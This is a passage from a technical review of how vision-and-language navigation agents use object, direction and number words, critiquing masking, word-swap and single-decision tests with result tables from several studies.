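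The outdoor agents also complete only 12 to 16% of routes before any masking, while people complete 92%. On about 1,400 test routes, VLN-Transformer completes roughly 14 fewer when object words are masked and 34 fewer in the control, so its extra loss of −9 comes from a difference of about 20 routes. The routes these agents complete may also be unusual. If most of them can be completed using turn words alone, masking will make directions look more important than they are on an ordinary route. Masking can't show any further loss on the 84 to 88% of routes that the agents already fail.

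### Replacing words instead of blanking them

Zhu and colleagues also replaced object words with random ones, so that "Go into the door" became "Go into the football". An agent that ignores nouns should perform no worse with "football" than with a blank, but one that looks for the named object should perform worse, because the wrong noun can send it to the wrong place.

On all three datasets, the Transformers did worse with wrong nouns than with blanks. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that Transformers are better at matching words to things in the images. But the replacements ignored the validity conditions for an edit. The same instruction now directs the agent toward "the sofa fountains", which few buildings contain, so the wrong noun rarely gives the agent a place to go. A pretrained language model might just perform poorly on nonsensical text, in which case the result would reveal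 little about what the agent sees.

Another of their experiments tests the link to vision more directly. They left the instruction unchanged and painted over the objects it mentions in the images, filling each object's box with the average colour around it. If an agent uses the word "table" to look for a table, hiding the table should lower its success about as much as masking the word. The six indoor agents lost 5% to 24% of their success when the mentioned objects were hidden, compared with 20% to 48% when the nouns in the text were masked. Hiding the same number of random objects lowered success nearly as much as hiding the mentioned ones, with a difference of only 2 to 5 points.

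The nouns helped these agents, but mostly not because the agents could see the particular objects. Part of the gap may come from nouns such as "hallway", which describe a whole space that would still be visible after the experimenter paints over the furniture. The agents may also have learned that certain nouns often accompany certain moves.

Mirroring some of the images reduced performance much more, by 30% to 59%. Zhu and colleagues see this as confirmation that indoor agents understand directions, since "the door on the right" now appears on the left. The losses could also have a simpler explanation, because a mirrored image shows every doorway in the wrong place, which would mislead even an agent that ignored the instruction.

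They tested number words on instructions that contained at least one number from 1 to 20 or an ordinal such as "third". These instructions have about two number words each. The table shows the change in success:

| Agent | Numbers masked | Numbers replaced | As many random words masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViL (RxR) | −4% | −3% | −6% |
| VLN-HAMT (RxR) | −5% | −6% | −3% |
| RCONCAT (Touchdown) | +3% | +1% | −5% |
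| ARC (Touchdown) | −7% | +2% | −4% |
| VLN-Transformer (Touchdown) | −3% | −11% | −6% |

VLN-HAMT and VLN-Transformer, the two Transformers here, do worse with wrong numbers than with blanks, and Zhu and colleagues infer that these models can reason about numbers to some extent. The evidence is thin. For VLN-HAMT the difference is one point. VLN-Transformer completed about 163 of roughly 1,000 routes with the full text, so its 11% loss is 18 routes, only 8 more than it lost when random words were missing. Many numbers also don't affect the route. For example, an agent can walk past "four chairs" without counting them. A useful test would edit only numbers that determine where to go, as in "the third door".

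### Masking words during training as well

Schumann and Riezler (2022), in *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas*, masked the same two kinds of word on Touchdown, but during training as well as testing. Their agent, ORAR, was much stronger than the ones Zhu and colleagues had used. It completed 29.1% of test routes in the part of Manhattan where it had trained and 14.9% in a part it had never seen.

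ORAR's task completion barely changed as Schumann and Riezler masked more object words. It fell significantly when they masked direction words, but remained high relative to the agent's normal performance. They call this surprising and contrast it with Zhu and colleagues' finding, which they describe as a fall almost to zero. That description fits ARC, but VLN-Transformer still completed more than half as many routes as it did without masking. Schumann and Riezler believe ORAR learned to infer the missing directions from the surrounding words or from repetition elsewhere in the instruction.

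The two results are compatible, because the designs measure different things. Suppose an instruction includes the words "turn left, away from the park". An agent trained on the full text can rely on "left" and never learn to use the park. If "left" is then masked in the test, it can't tell which way to turn. An agent trained without the word has to find another cue, and the park may work nearly as well. Masking only in the test therefore shows what a particular trained agent depends on, while masking in training too shows how well an agent can manage without the word after a chance to learn an alternative.

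If ORAR does equally well without object words, either those words add nothing useful to the rest of the instruction or ORAR cannot use them. Other experiments with ORAR favour the second explanation. A landmark helps only if the agent can recognise it in the street, and ORAR got little from its images. On map2seq, another set of written routes through the same streets, it completed 30.3% of routes in the unseen area with images and 30.5% without them. ORAR depended much more on an input giving the number of streets that leave the current point. Without that input, it completed only 7.1% of the same routes.

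A later agent, *VELMA* (Schumann, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), made better use of landmarks. One language model listed the landmarks in each instruction, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, checked whether each was in view. The system added the results to a running text description, for example that there was a park on the agent's left, and a second language model used this description to choose the next move.

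To measure what the landmarks contributed, Schumann and colleagues trained a version that never received these reports. Its instructions still mentioned the landmarks, but it could not detect them. Completion fell from 23.4% to 15.0% on Touchdown's development routes, but only from 41.3% to 37.8% on map2seq. Touchdown's instructions therefore contain useful information about objects, and the earlier agents probably neglected it more because of their weak vision than because of how people write directions. Zhu and colleagues had suspected this because all three of their outdoor agents used a small image network, ResNet-18.

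VELMA also outperformed the outdoor agents of 2021. Its best version completed 26.4% of Touchdown test routes in an unseen area, compared with 1.9% for RCONCAT and 3.1% for VLN-Transformer. Those two agents completed 12% and 16% in Zhu and colleagues' study, but on streets they had seen in training. The comparison with VELMA is not exact, because Schumann and colleagues changed how the simulator handles turns at junctions, and that change by itself helped ORAR.

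### Models built on pretrained vision-language models

Today's agents start with far better vision and language abilities. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) tested four navigation VLAs on R2R-CE. CorrectNav was trained further on its own mistakes, DualVLN passes its plan to a separate network that produces the movement, AwareVLN can write out its reasoning before it acts, and NaVILA was designed for walking robots. The first three succeed on about 65% of R2R-CE episodes and NaVILA on about 54%.

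Their word tests make little use of success rates and instead use the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which measures how much a model's next moves change when part of its input changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) devised the score in *Embodied Interpretability* to find out which parts of an image influence a robot arm. They use teacher forcing, so each prediction starts from the same history and an early change can't build up into a completely different run. In its original definition, the score is the divergence between the model's action probabilities before and after the change, added up over the run.

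Makowski and colleagues adapted it to navigation by comparing where the predicted moves would take the agent. For an edit $k$ at step $t$, the effect is

$$\delta_k=\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\left[\mathrm{MSE}\left(a_{t+j},\tilde a^{\,k}_{t+j}\right)+\lambda\,\angle\left(\phi_{t+j},\tilde\phi^{\,k}_{t+j}\right)\right].$$

Here $h$ is the number of moves the model predicts at once, $a$ is the agent's position after each move, and $\phi$ is its heading. The tilde marks the same quantities under the edited input. MSE is the mean squared difference between the two positions, and $\angle$ is the angle between the two headings. The factor $\lambda$ is the length of a forward step divided by the size of a turn, which puts distances and angles on a common scale. A word's score is the average effect of all the edits that included it.

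For example, a model might predict one move at a time, with steps of 0.25 metres and turns of 15 degrees. If an edit changes its prediction from a left turn to a right turn, the position stays the same but the heading differs by 30 degrees, so the effect is 0.25/15 × 30, or 0.5. If the prediction doesn't change, the effect is zero. The score counts any change in the prediction, whether or not the change is correct.

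In the deletion test, Makowski and colleagues removed one, three or five words at a time at about 100 points along the routes. They had marked by hand the part of each instruction that mattered for the next decision, usually a whole step such as "go down the stairs and turn right". They then checked whether the words with the highest scores were in the marked part.

| Model | Highest-scoring word is in the relevant part | Share of the top 15 words in the relevant part | Cases where every score was zero |
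|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 51% | 38% | 32% |
| AwareVLN | 42% | 36% | 48% |
| DualVLN | 41% | 34% | 20% |
| NaVILA | 34% | 29% | 3% |

The table doesn't include a chance level, but the third column roughly indicates it. Fifteen words are about half of a typical R2R instruction, so the share of relevant words among them should be fairly close to the share in the whole instruction. Compared with this estimate of chance, CorrectNav's top word is relevant clearly more often, and NaVILA's only slightly more often.

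NaVILA seems to react to almost any deletion, relevant or not, since it combines low precision with few zeros. Makowski and colleagues interpret this combination as a strong dependence on the step NaVILA is currently carrying out, but the low precision is hard to reconcile with that. Some of the reactions could also be noise, because they report no repeated runs under the unchanged instruction.

The ranking of the other models is also uncertain. When every word scores zero, there is no highest-scoring word, and Makowski and colleagues do not explain how they treated these cases. The percentages all fit a total of 108 cases with these included. If they were counted as misses, excluding them would put AwareVLN ahead of CorrectNav: AwareVLN's top word was relevant in 45 of the remaining 56 cases (80%), and CorrectNav's in 55 of 73 (75%).

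A second test replaced words with their antonyms, starting at the beginning of the instruction and gradually covering more of it. A model that keeps track of its place in the instruction should react to errors in the step it has reached and ignore errors in steps it has finished. CorrectNav and DualVLN come closest to this pattern, because their later decisions stay stable until the replacements reach further into the text. NaVILA reacts mainly at the start of a route, and its later moves seem to depend more on visual input. AwareVLN is less sensitive to the text early in a route than near the end, where it behaves erratically regardless of how many words were replaced. Makowski and colleagues have no explanation for this, and they find no pattern common to all four models.

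Predicting success rates from these scores would be risky. When Makowski and colleagues blurred the models' stored images of the route instead of editing the text, CorrectNav's predicted moves changed substantially. Yet in full runs with 90% of those images blurred, it still succeeded 36% of the time, down from 56%. AwareVLN's predictions changed less, but its success rate fell further, from 58% to 16%. A model that changes its next move may recover a few steps later, and the study includes no full runs with edited instructions.

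These results do not show whether current models rely more on objects or on directions, because Makowski and colleagues do not separate their results by type of word. In the few selected examples they show for CorrectNav, both kinds have high scores, including "stop", "through" and "kitchen". Jiang and colleagues also masked words for NaVid, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav, but only words that matter little for the route, such as stopwords and some adjectives.

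### Unfamiliar blanks and redundant words

Masking a word can hurt an agent's performance simply because the agent never saw a blank in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, make this argument about models that classify text. A model doesn't learn how to treat a symbol that never appears in its training data, so its response to that symbol depends partly on its random initial weights. In their example, a model labels single words as positive or negative. When the word is masked, the model receives the same blank every time. Its output then doesn't reflect what it learned from the words, but the measured importance of every word depends on that output.

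Zhu and colleagues' controls suggest that familiarity with blanks affects results in navigation. When they masked as many random words as there were object words, the Transformers lost 8% on R2R, while the recurrent agents lost 26% to 31%. The Transformers also lost less on RxR (23% against 35%) and on Touchdown (15% against 44% to 55%). One likely reason is that researchers often pretrain Transformers by having them fill in blanks. If so, part of the difference between the agents reflects their familiarity with blanks rather than how they use words. Subtracting the control's loss helps, but it can't remove the problem entirely, because a blank in place of a noun may be less familiar to an agent than a blank in place of "the".

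Hase and colleagues propose adding a copy of every training example with most of its words masked at random. This lowered their classifiers' accuracy by 0.7 points on average. A navigation agent trained this way would see masked words during training, but would still see "left" and "right" often enough to learn to use them. Masked instructions would therefore not be unfamiliar input, as they were in Zhu and colleagues' test, and the agent would not have to manage without any direction words, as it did in Schumann and Riezler's training.

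Even if the agent were familiar with blanks, redundancy would still be a problem. If "left" and "away from the park" each suffice to identify the turn, an agent that uses both will still turn correctly when either one is removed, so both will appear unimportant. Deleting several words at once shows that the agent relies on these cues only if the deleted words include both. Makowski and colleagues attribute AwareVLN's many zero scores to the model recovering missing information from context in this way. But a model that ignored the instruction and followed the corridor would also score zero. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenter has to ask for a different turn.

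## Swapping left and right

The simplest way to ask for a different turn is to swap "left" and "right". Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, did this to R2R instructions for buildings the agents had not seen in training. They tested two path-ranking agents, VLN-BERT and Airbert, and one step-by-step agent, Recurrent VLN-BERT. Airbert extends VLN-BERT with pretraining on images and captions from Airbnb listings.

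They also masked words by part of speech and from two lists of their own, one of object words and one of thirteen spatial words such as "left", "straight", "toward" and "past". All three agents had trained on complete instructions. The table gives their success rates in percent.

| Change to the instruction | VLN-BERT | Airbert | Recurrent VLN-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.90 | 66.45 | 62.75 |
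| Nouns masked | 43.68 | 49.94 | 43.93 |
| Object words masked | 50.40 | 57.47 | 54.63 |
| Verbs masked | 55.77 | 65.94 | 58.02 |
| Adjectives masked | 55.77 | 65.82 | 59.17 |
| Numbers masked | 55.94 | 63.64 | 62.91 |
| Spatial words masked | 55.64 | 64.58 | 49.64 |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 55.56 | 65.82 | 54.66 |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.07 | 66.03 | 46.70 |

Masking nouns lowers each agent's score by 12 to 19 points. Some of that drop may come from the number of words removed, since nouns are the most common words in R2R, at about eight per instruction, and Hahn and colleagues ran no control that masked random words. But the number of missing words can't explain the whole pattern, because VLN-BERT loses 5.5 points when about three object words are masked and only 0.3 when about four spatial words are.

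The path-ranking agents, VLN-BERT and Airbert, depend on the names of things and hardly at all on directions. Hahn and colleagues make a stronger claim, that these agents lose less than 2% from every kind of masking except nouns, but their own results contradict it. Masking object words, which are mostly nouns, lowers VLN-BERT's score by 5.5 points and Airbert's by 9, and masking numbers lowers Airbert's by 2.8.

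### Why unchanged success is a bad result

Success still means reaching the original goal, so an agent that follows the swapped instruction, which leads elsewhere, should fail. After the swap, VLN-BERT reached the original goal slightly more often and Airbert slightly less often. The test set has 783 routes with about three instructions each, so the differences are about four episodes for VLN-BERT and ten for Airbert. New successes and new failures could cancel out in these totals, but a swap that redirected an agent would cause far more new failures than new successes.

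Recurrent VLN-BERT's success falls by 8 points when "left" and "right" are masked, and by another 8 when they are swapped. Both changes remove the correct word, so the larger fall from swapping suggests that the agent acts on the wrong word. Unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain the difference, because a swapped instruction such as "turn right" is still ordinary English, unlike a masked one.

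PREVALENT, another step-by-step agent, shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Its success rate falls from 58.02% to 51.60% with the words masked and to 47.87% with them swapped. Yang and colleagues also found that step-by-step agents responded strongly to "left" and "right" when tested at single decision points. But success rates don't show where the agents went instead, and the swap may simply have confused some of them.

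### What the remaining 46.70% means

Recurrent VLN-BERT still reaches the original goal in 46.70% of episodes, about three-quarters of its normal rate. Some of these successes don't mean the agent ignored its instruction, because the swap doesn't change an instruction that contains neither "left" nor "right". In other episodes, there may be no other turn to take, or the agent may follow the swapped direction and then use landmarks to find its way back. FAST, an agent that can backtrack, did comparatively well with mirrored views, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that it recovered from some of its wrong turns.

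People can also often reach the goal despite wrong directions. Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, collected new instructions for 340 R2R routes and had three people follow each one in the simulator. People reached the goal 75.1% of the time with the original instructions and 58.9% of the time, or 78% as often, when Zhao and colleagues randomly replaced direction phrases with alternatives. By the same measure, Recurrent VLN-BERT retains 74% of its success rate, PREVALENT 83%, Airbert 99% and VLN-BERT all of it.

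The comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues' instructions were nearly twice as long as R2R's and their replacements included pairs such as "up" and "down". Still, it shows that someone who knows left from right can often reach the original goal despite wrong directions. People worked harder to get there, taking 61 seconds instead of 54 and looking at more of the scene before setting off, and they rated the instructions less accurate. An agent that ignores the turn direction doesn't need this extra effort, but success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent ignored the direction or noticed the conflict and recovered.

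### Why the path-ranking agents ignore the turn

Hahn and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the route each agent sees. A path-ranking agent can check whether a whole path passes a piano and ends at a sofa without working out which way the path turns. A step-by-step agent at a fork can't see the piano around the corner, so it needs the word "left".

VLN-BERT received the information it needed to tell left from right. In *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web*, Majumdar, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) gave it the position of each panorama in the path and the heading of each image region relative to the direction of travel. They did this because an object on the left ends up on the right when the agent walks the other way.

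VLN-BERT's training may explain why it made so little use of "left" and "right". It learned to rank paths by picking the one successful path out of four. If the three wrong paths pass through different rooms, the model can find the correct one from landmarks alone, with little need to learn what "left" means.

Access to the whole path does not always have this effect. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to score how well an instruction fits a complete route, and their training examples included instructions with swapped direction phrases, labelled as wrong. They measured the probability that the model scores a sound instruction above a swapped one, where 50% is chance. It was 85% for their best overall model, 89% for a version trained with direction swaps as its only altered examples, and 71% for a version trained without altered examples. Some swapped phrases may sound odd on any route,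 which would let the model detect them from the text alone. Even so, the gain from training suggests that seeing the whole path allows the shortcut, but the training examples determine whether the model learns to rely on it.

Hahn and colleagues also mention cascading errors, in which one wrong turn can ruin the rest of a step-by-step agent's episode. This could enlarge Recurrent VLN-BERT's 16-point fall, but it can't explain why the path-ranking agents' scores barely fall, especially since masking nouns lowers Airbert's performance nearly as much as Recurrent VLN-BERT's.

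The distinctive houses in R2R are another possible cause. If only one path passes a grand piano, the word "piano" may be enough to identify that path. But all three agents faced the same houses and instructions, so distinctive houses alone can't explain why the agents differed. They may well explain why matching nouns is so effective for an agent that sees whole paths. Testing the same agents in a hotel with forty similar rooms would help settle this.

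The list of candidate paths may also explain the result, though Hahn and colleagues don't discuss this. VLN-BERT ranks up to 30 paths proposed by another instruction-following agent, which uses a beam search that keeps the most promising partial routes at each step. If that agent received the original instruction, it had already used the word "left" to compile the list, so most of the candidates may have turned the correct way, and the route that the swapped instruction described may have been missing. Hahn and colleagues don't specify which version of the instruction the agent received.

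This uncertainty also affects their two baselines. VLN-BERT still picks a successful path in 30.23% of episodes with every word masked, and in 26.52% with all the images masked. On R2R's separate test set, an agent that picks a random direction and moves five steps succeeds 13% of the time. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the dataset is heavily biased. That may be true, but if the candidate paths came from an agent that had read the instruction, even a random choice among them would benefit from the instruction.

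### Attempts to retrain VLN-BERT

Hahn and colleagues tried three changes to VLN-BERT's training. In the first, they shuffled the images along the correct path and used the shuffled path as an additional wrong answer, so that the model had to use the order of the images. They took the idea from *Airbert* (2021), which introduced a similar training objective.

The second change added ten rounds of training in which the model had to fill in every spatial word, with all the other words and images visible. Ordinary pretraining masks 15% of words at random, so the model seldom has to predict "left" or "right". Hahn and colleagues combined this training with the shuffled paths.

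For the third, they generated about 6,000 new paths through the training buildings and used rules to write instructions for them that gave many directions but mentioned almost no objects. One example is "Go forward and walk 3 meters. Turn right, and walk one meter. Stop."

| Success rate (%) | Original training | Shuffled paths | Shuffled paths and spatial words | Generated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
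| Full instruction | 55.90 | 59.00 | 60.62 | 54.53 |
| "Left" and "right" masked | 55.56 | 58.24 | 60.41 | 54.45 |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.07 | 56.41 | 57.43 | 53.98 |
| Effect of the swap (points) | +0.17 | −2.59 | −3.19 | −0.55 |
| Nouns masked | 43.68 | 45.76 | 43.34 | 40.27 |
| All words masked | 30.23 | 28.99 | 31.89 | 25.71 |
| All images masked | 26.52 | 18.86 | 21.41 | 13.96 |

The combined training raises success to 60.62%, and swapping left and right then lowers it by 3.19 points. Most of this sensitivity to the swap already appears with the shuffled paths alone, so the extra practice with spatial words adds little. Even after the combined training, VLN-BERT keeps 95% of its success under the swap, far more than people or Recurrent VLN-BERT do.

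Shuffling may not be a dependable remedy. Airbert's training included it, yet the swap lowers Airbert's score by only 0.42 points. Training results also varied for reasons unrelated to the method. When Hahn and colleagues retrained the standard VLN-BERT, its success rate was 3.36 points below the published figure, which they attributed to different hardware and drivers. That gap is about as large as the 3.1 points that shuffling added. The drop caused by the swap is measured within one trained model, so this problem affects it less, but only repeated training could show how stable it is.

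(Hahn and colleagues call the 3.19 points the largest loss for any path-ranking agent outside noun masking. Yet masking object words costs the same retrained model 8.26 points.)

The generated instructions barely changed the model's response to the swap. One likely reason is that the model saw them while it was learning to fill in missing words and image regions, but learned to rank paths from the original human-written instructions, where landmarks alone may again have been enough to identify the right path. In their conclusion, Hahn and colleagues credit the extra paths with improving the model, but success rose only in buildings from the training set, from 66.67% to 68.04%, and fell slightly in new ones.

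They also tried the spatial-word exercise and the generated instructions on Recurrent VLN-BERT. The exercise changed its success by less than 0.1%, and the generated instructions improved it by about 1.5%.

### Scoring the turn itself

Hahn and colleagues had no reference route for the swapped text, so they couldn't count how often agents reached the place it described. Pairs of real routes that divide at a fork would provide a reference route. Hahn and colleagues did find that the average route has 1.67 turns of more than 30 degrees, and that the agent could have gone another way at 92.87% of them. But they counted going straight ahead as another way, so the opposite turn was probably available less often.

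They also swapped every "left" and "right" in an instruction, including those that locate a landmark, as in "the door on the left". Many of the swapped instructions therefore probably had no correct route.

In *What Should a Navigator Remember?*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided several of these problems in a test on R2R-CE. They reversed only the first turn word, and only where it was a command to move. The original route had to turn 45 to 135 degrees in the stated direction within its first 5 metres, and there had to be somewhere to stand 2 metres away on the opposite side. They kept 82 episodes, half with "left" in the original instruction and half with "right", and recorded which way the agent set off. These requirements cover only the first few steps, so the rest of the instruction could still be false.

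They tested three step-by-step agents. AwareVLN is a navigation VLA, while CA-Nav and their own system use pretrained models without navigation training. CA-Nav's language model only divides the instruction into subgoals. The table shows how often each agent set off in the direction given by the reversed word.

| Agent | Under the original word | Under the reversed word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
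| Peng and colleagues' system | 13% | 71% | +57 points |
| AwareVLN | 7% | 44% | +37 points |
| CA-Nav | 27% | 27% | 0 |

AwareVLN responds to the swapped word, but it still sets off in the original direction in 55% of the reversed episodes. Under the original instructions, 91.5% of its first turns were correct, which suggested that it followed instructions closely. AwareVLN navigates much better than Peng and colleagues' system, which succeeds on only 26% of R2R-CE episodes but follows the reversed word far more often.

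A fall in success can be misleading. When the word is reversed, CA-Nav's success at the original goal drops from 26% to 17%, although the reversal has no overall effect on its first turn. The drop is only seven episodes and may be chance, but anyone who saw only the success rates might have concluded that CA-Nav was following the new word. Hahn and colleagues had only success rates for Recurrent VLN-BERT. Their comparison between masking and swapping makes that conclusion safer for their agent, but it is not a substitute for a record of the agent's turns.

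Peng and colleagues also tested how much of the route description AwareVLN needed by removing all but the last annotated piece of the instruction on 174 episodes. Its success rate fell from 62% to 35%, so it could often reach the goal without any of the earlier turns. An agent could therefore succeed in many episodes after a swap without following the altered word, or even using it.

In *AlphaNav*, Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two versions of a small navigation VLA, which also moves step by step. They swapped "left" and "right" in the first clause of 389 R2R-CE instructions. In the basic version, 44% of first turns reversed and success fell by 8.5 points. The other version had also trained on episodes in which the agent started out facing a random direction and, if it needed to turn, the instruction opened with a clause such as "Turn around". This version succeeded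 more often on the full set (43.0% against 39.4%), but only 21% of its first turns reversed and its success fell by 4.1 points. Karim and colleagues trained each version only once, so the difference may not be stable.

Neither of these newer studies includes a path-ranking agent, so the evidence that such agents ignore "left" and "right" still comes from VLN-BERT and Airbert, two closely related models.

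## Changing the instruction at a single decision point

Peng and colleagues looked only at the agent's first turn, so later mistakes couldn't affect the result. Teacher forcing allows a similar test at any point on a route. The experimenter moves the agent along a reference route and ignores the moves it proposes, so the agent receives the same images as on a perfect run. At the chosen point, the experimenter records the probabilities the agent gives to its next actions, then repeats the procedure with a different instruction.

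Suppose the edit concerns the third junction. In a full run, an agent that goes wrong at the first junction never reaches the third, so its result can't show how it responds to the edited word. With teacher forcing, every agent reaches the third junction facing the same way. The experimenter also knows which exits lie to the left, so can identify a correct action even if nobody has recorded a whole route for the new wording. Measuring the probability of each action can also reveal a response that doesn't change the agent's choice. If the word "left" raises the probability of going left from 10% to 40% and lowers that of going forward from 80% to 50%, the agent still goes forward.

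Testing a single decision doesn't show whether the agent would notice a missing landmark and turn back, or whether it would finish the route. The agent also arrives at the decision point with a history of correct moves that it might not have made by itself. Yang and colleagues checked whether this disrupts HAMT, one of the Transformers in Zhu and colleagues' masking tests. With the full instruction, HAMT succeeded in 42.49% of episodes when it walked the whole route and in 52.94% when the researchers moved it along the first part. A gain was expected because HAMT had less of the route left to get wrong, but it can evidently take over midway.

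### Adding a sentence to a shortened route

In 2023, Yang and colleagues built such a test from English RxR instructions for buildings that the agents had not seen in training. RxR records where the annotator was at each word, so they could cut a route at a viewpoint and keep only the words that led up to it. They then added one sentence, such as "Turn left and walk forward", and compared the agent's probabilities at the cut with and without it. (Agents on the graph can't turn on the spot, so the sentence has to ask for a step as well.)

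The direction tests used only viewpoints that offered a real choice. Each object test had an object in view within 3 metres, a neighbouring viewpoint within 15 degrees of the object's direction, and at least two neighbouring viewpoints for the agent to choose from. The object tests excluded doors, windows and other fixtures, because a room often has several and "walk towards the door" would then have no single answer. This produced between 3,091 and 6,745 tests for each direction, and 839 for objects.

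They estimated the effect of the added sentence with this mixed-effects model:

$$y_i=(w+w_{\text{building}}+w_{\text{route}})\,x_i+c+c_{\text{building}}+c_{\text{route}}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the probability that the agent gives to the correct moves in test $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 with the added sentence and 0 without it. Each building and route has its own baseline ($c$) and its own response to the sentence ($w$ with a subscript). The $w$ without a subscript is the effect of the sentence after accounting for these differences. The estimates for HAMT were as follows.

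| Added sentence | Correct direction | Effect on the probability of a correct move |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn left and walk forward" | left | +0.38 |
| "Turn right and walk forward" | right | +0.44 |
| "Turn around and go to your right" | back left | +0.43 |
| "Turn around and go to your left" | back right | +0.48 |
| "Walk forward" | forward | +0.16 |
| "Turn around and walk forward" | backward | +0.16 |
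| "Walk towards the" and an object | within 15 degrees of the object | +0.069 |

HAMT clearly responded to turn instructions. "Walk forward" had a smaller effect, probably because HAMT mostly went forward anyway when it moved at all. About a third of the moves in the RxR training routes change the heading by less than 15 degrees. When told to turn around and walk forward, HAMT also assigned much of its probability to viewpoints at the back left and back right. Naming an object had little effect, and the errors resembled those of a simple agent that prefers whichever viewpoint is closest to straight ahead.

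The comparison has a weakness that matters most for objects. A shortened instruction implies that the agent should stop where the text ends, and HAMT assigned about 65% of its probability to stopping there. That figure fell to about 19% when a direction was added and to 37% when an object was added. Any added sentence that asks for movement would shift some probability from stopping to moving, and part of it would go to the correct viewpoint by chance.

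By a rough calculation, moving more often could explain about 4 of the 6.9 points. With the object named, HAMT gave 12% of its probability to the correct viewpoints, so subtracting the effect suggests about 5.1% without the sentence. The probability of moving at all rose from 35% to 63%, or 1.8 times. If HAMT had only moved more often, regardless of where the object was, 5.1% would have become about 9.2%, which leaves under 3 points for the object's name. This calculation assumes that the two published figures count probability in the same way. Moving more often can't explain the large effects for the back left and back right, because HAMT hardly ever went there unprompted.

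Yang and colleagues could have avoided the problem by comparing two sentences that both ask for movement, such as "walk towards the bed" and "walk towards the chair". Their test of stopping was closer to this. HAMT's probability of stopping was 0.72 when the instruction ended with "This is your destination" or a similar sentence, and 0.65 when the text ended without one. They also compared both kinds of ending with instructions that went on to describe one more step, and estimated that an explicit or implied instruction to stop raised the probability of stopping by 0.36.

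### A score without a baseline

To compare agents, Yang and colleagues averaged the probability that each one gives to the correct actions once the sentence is there. For agent $f$ and skill $s$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Score}(f,s)=\frac{1}{|E_s|}\sum_{e\in E_s}\ \sum_{a\in N_e}P_f\left(a\mid\tau_e,\,I_e+I^{\text{added}}_e\right),$$

where $E_s$ is the set of tests for that skill, $N_e$ the set of correct actions in test $e$, $\tau_e$ the route up to the cut, and $I_e$ the shortened instruction. The table gives the scores as percentages. The two versions of EnvDrop differ in the network that processes their images.

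| Skill | EnvDrop | EnvDrop with CLIP | HAMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 62.65 | 66.76 | 71.65 |
| Turn | 27.14 | 27.45 | 43.74 |
| Object | 11.06 | 12.83 | 12.00 |
| Room | 23.64 | 26.82 | 26.63 |
| Average | 31.12 | 33.47 | 38.50 |

The agents rank in the same order by average score as they do on RxR as a whole, and Yang and colleagues conclude that better agents tend to have better skills, though not equally in all of them. But the score doesn't subtract what the agent would have done without the added sentence. An agent that ignores the instruction and chooses evenly among four actions, one of them correct, scores 25. HAMT scores 71.65 for stopping, but it already scored about 65 without the sentence telling it that it had arrived.

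Including the baseline changes the ranking for objects. EnvDrop with CLIP scores higher than HAMT (12.83 against 12.00), but naming the object made a correct move 6.9 points more likely for HAMT and only about 4 points more likely for EnvDrop with CLIP. For rooms, the two agents' scores are nearly equal, but the added sentence brought HAMT 0.26 metres closer to the named room and EnvDrop with CLIP only 0.10 metres.

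HAMT's large lead on turns comes mainly from the instructions that begin with "turn around", which had practically no effect on the correct direction for either version of EnvDrop. When told to turn around and go to its right, EnvDrop tended to just go right. "Turn left" and "turn right" had effects of 0.36 and 0.34 on EnvDrop with CLIP, not far below HAMT's. A single score for turning therefore makes it look as if EnvDrop confuses left and right, when it actually has trouble with a two-part instruction.

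### Left and right from the same starting view

In *Navigating the Nuances*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two requests for movement. They wrote "atomic" instructions, each for a single action such as turning, taking a flight of stairs or walking to a landmark, and placed the agent where the instruction applies. For turns, they chose 192 starting views with clearly separate exits and gave each one both a "turn left" and a "turn right" instruction. The agent succeeds if its first move falls within a 120-degree sector on the correct side.

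The Dual Success Rate counts a starting view as a success only if the agent makes both turns correctly. All the agents trained on R2R did much worse by this measure than on single turns. ScaleVLN, which was trained on a very large set of generated routes, followed "turn right" 18.23 percentage points more often than "turn left", a difference of 35 starting views out of 192.

The table sets three of the skills beside ordinary R2R success. The column for turns also includes "turn around".

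| Agent | R2R success | Turns | Landmarks | Numbered rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 15.88% | 36.79% | 30.22% | 7.69% |
| Seq2Seq (the first R2R agent) | 21.46% | 75.30% | 22.04% | 21.79% |
| HAMT | 63.22% | 79.62% | 36.05% | 28.21% |
| BEVBert | 75.18% | 63.21% | 30.22% | 24.35% |
| ScaleVLN | 80.97% | 72.88% | 29.92% | 26.92% |
| NavGPT4v (GPT-4 with images) | 41.30% | 92.68% | 62.87% | 39.13% |
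| People | – | 95.83% | 89.44% | 89.13% |

BEVBert reaches the goal on R2R more than three times as often as Seq2Seq but follows simple turns less often. This is probably partly because Seq2Seq has actions called "left" and "right", while BEVBert must work out which viewpoint the word refers to. The instructions are also far shorter than R2R's, and an agent trained only on whole routes may handle a single sentence badly. Yang and colleagues used shortened routes, which are closer to the training data, but they also found that agents responded weakly to objects. This fits the landmark column, where BEVBert and ScaleVLN do no better than random moves.

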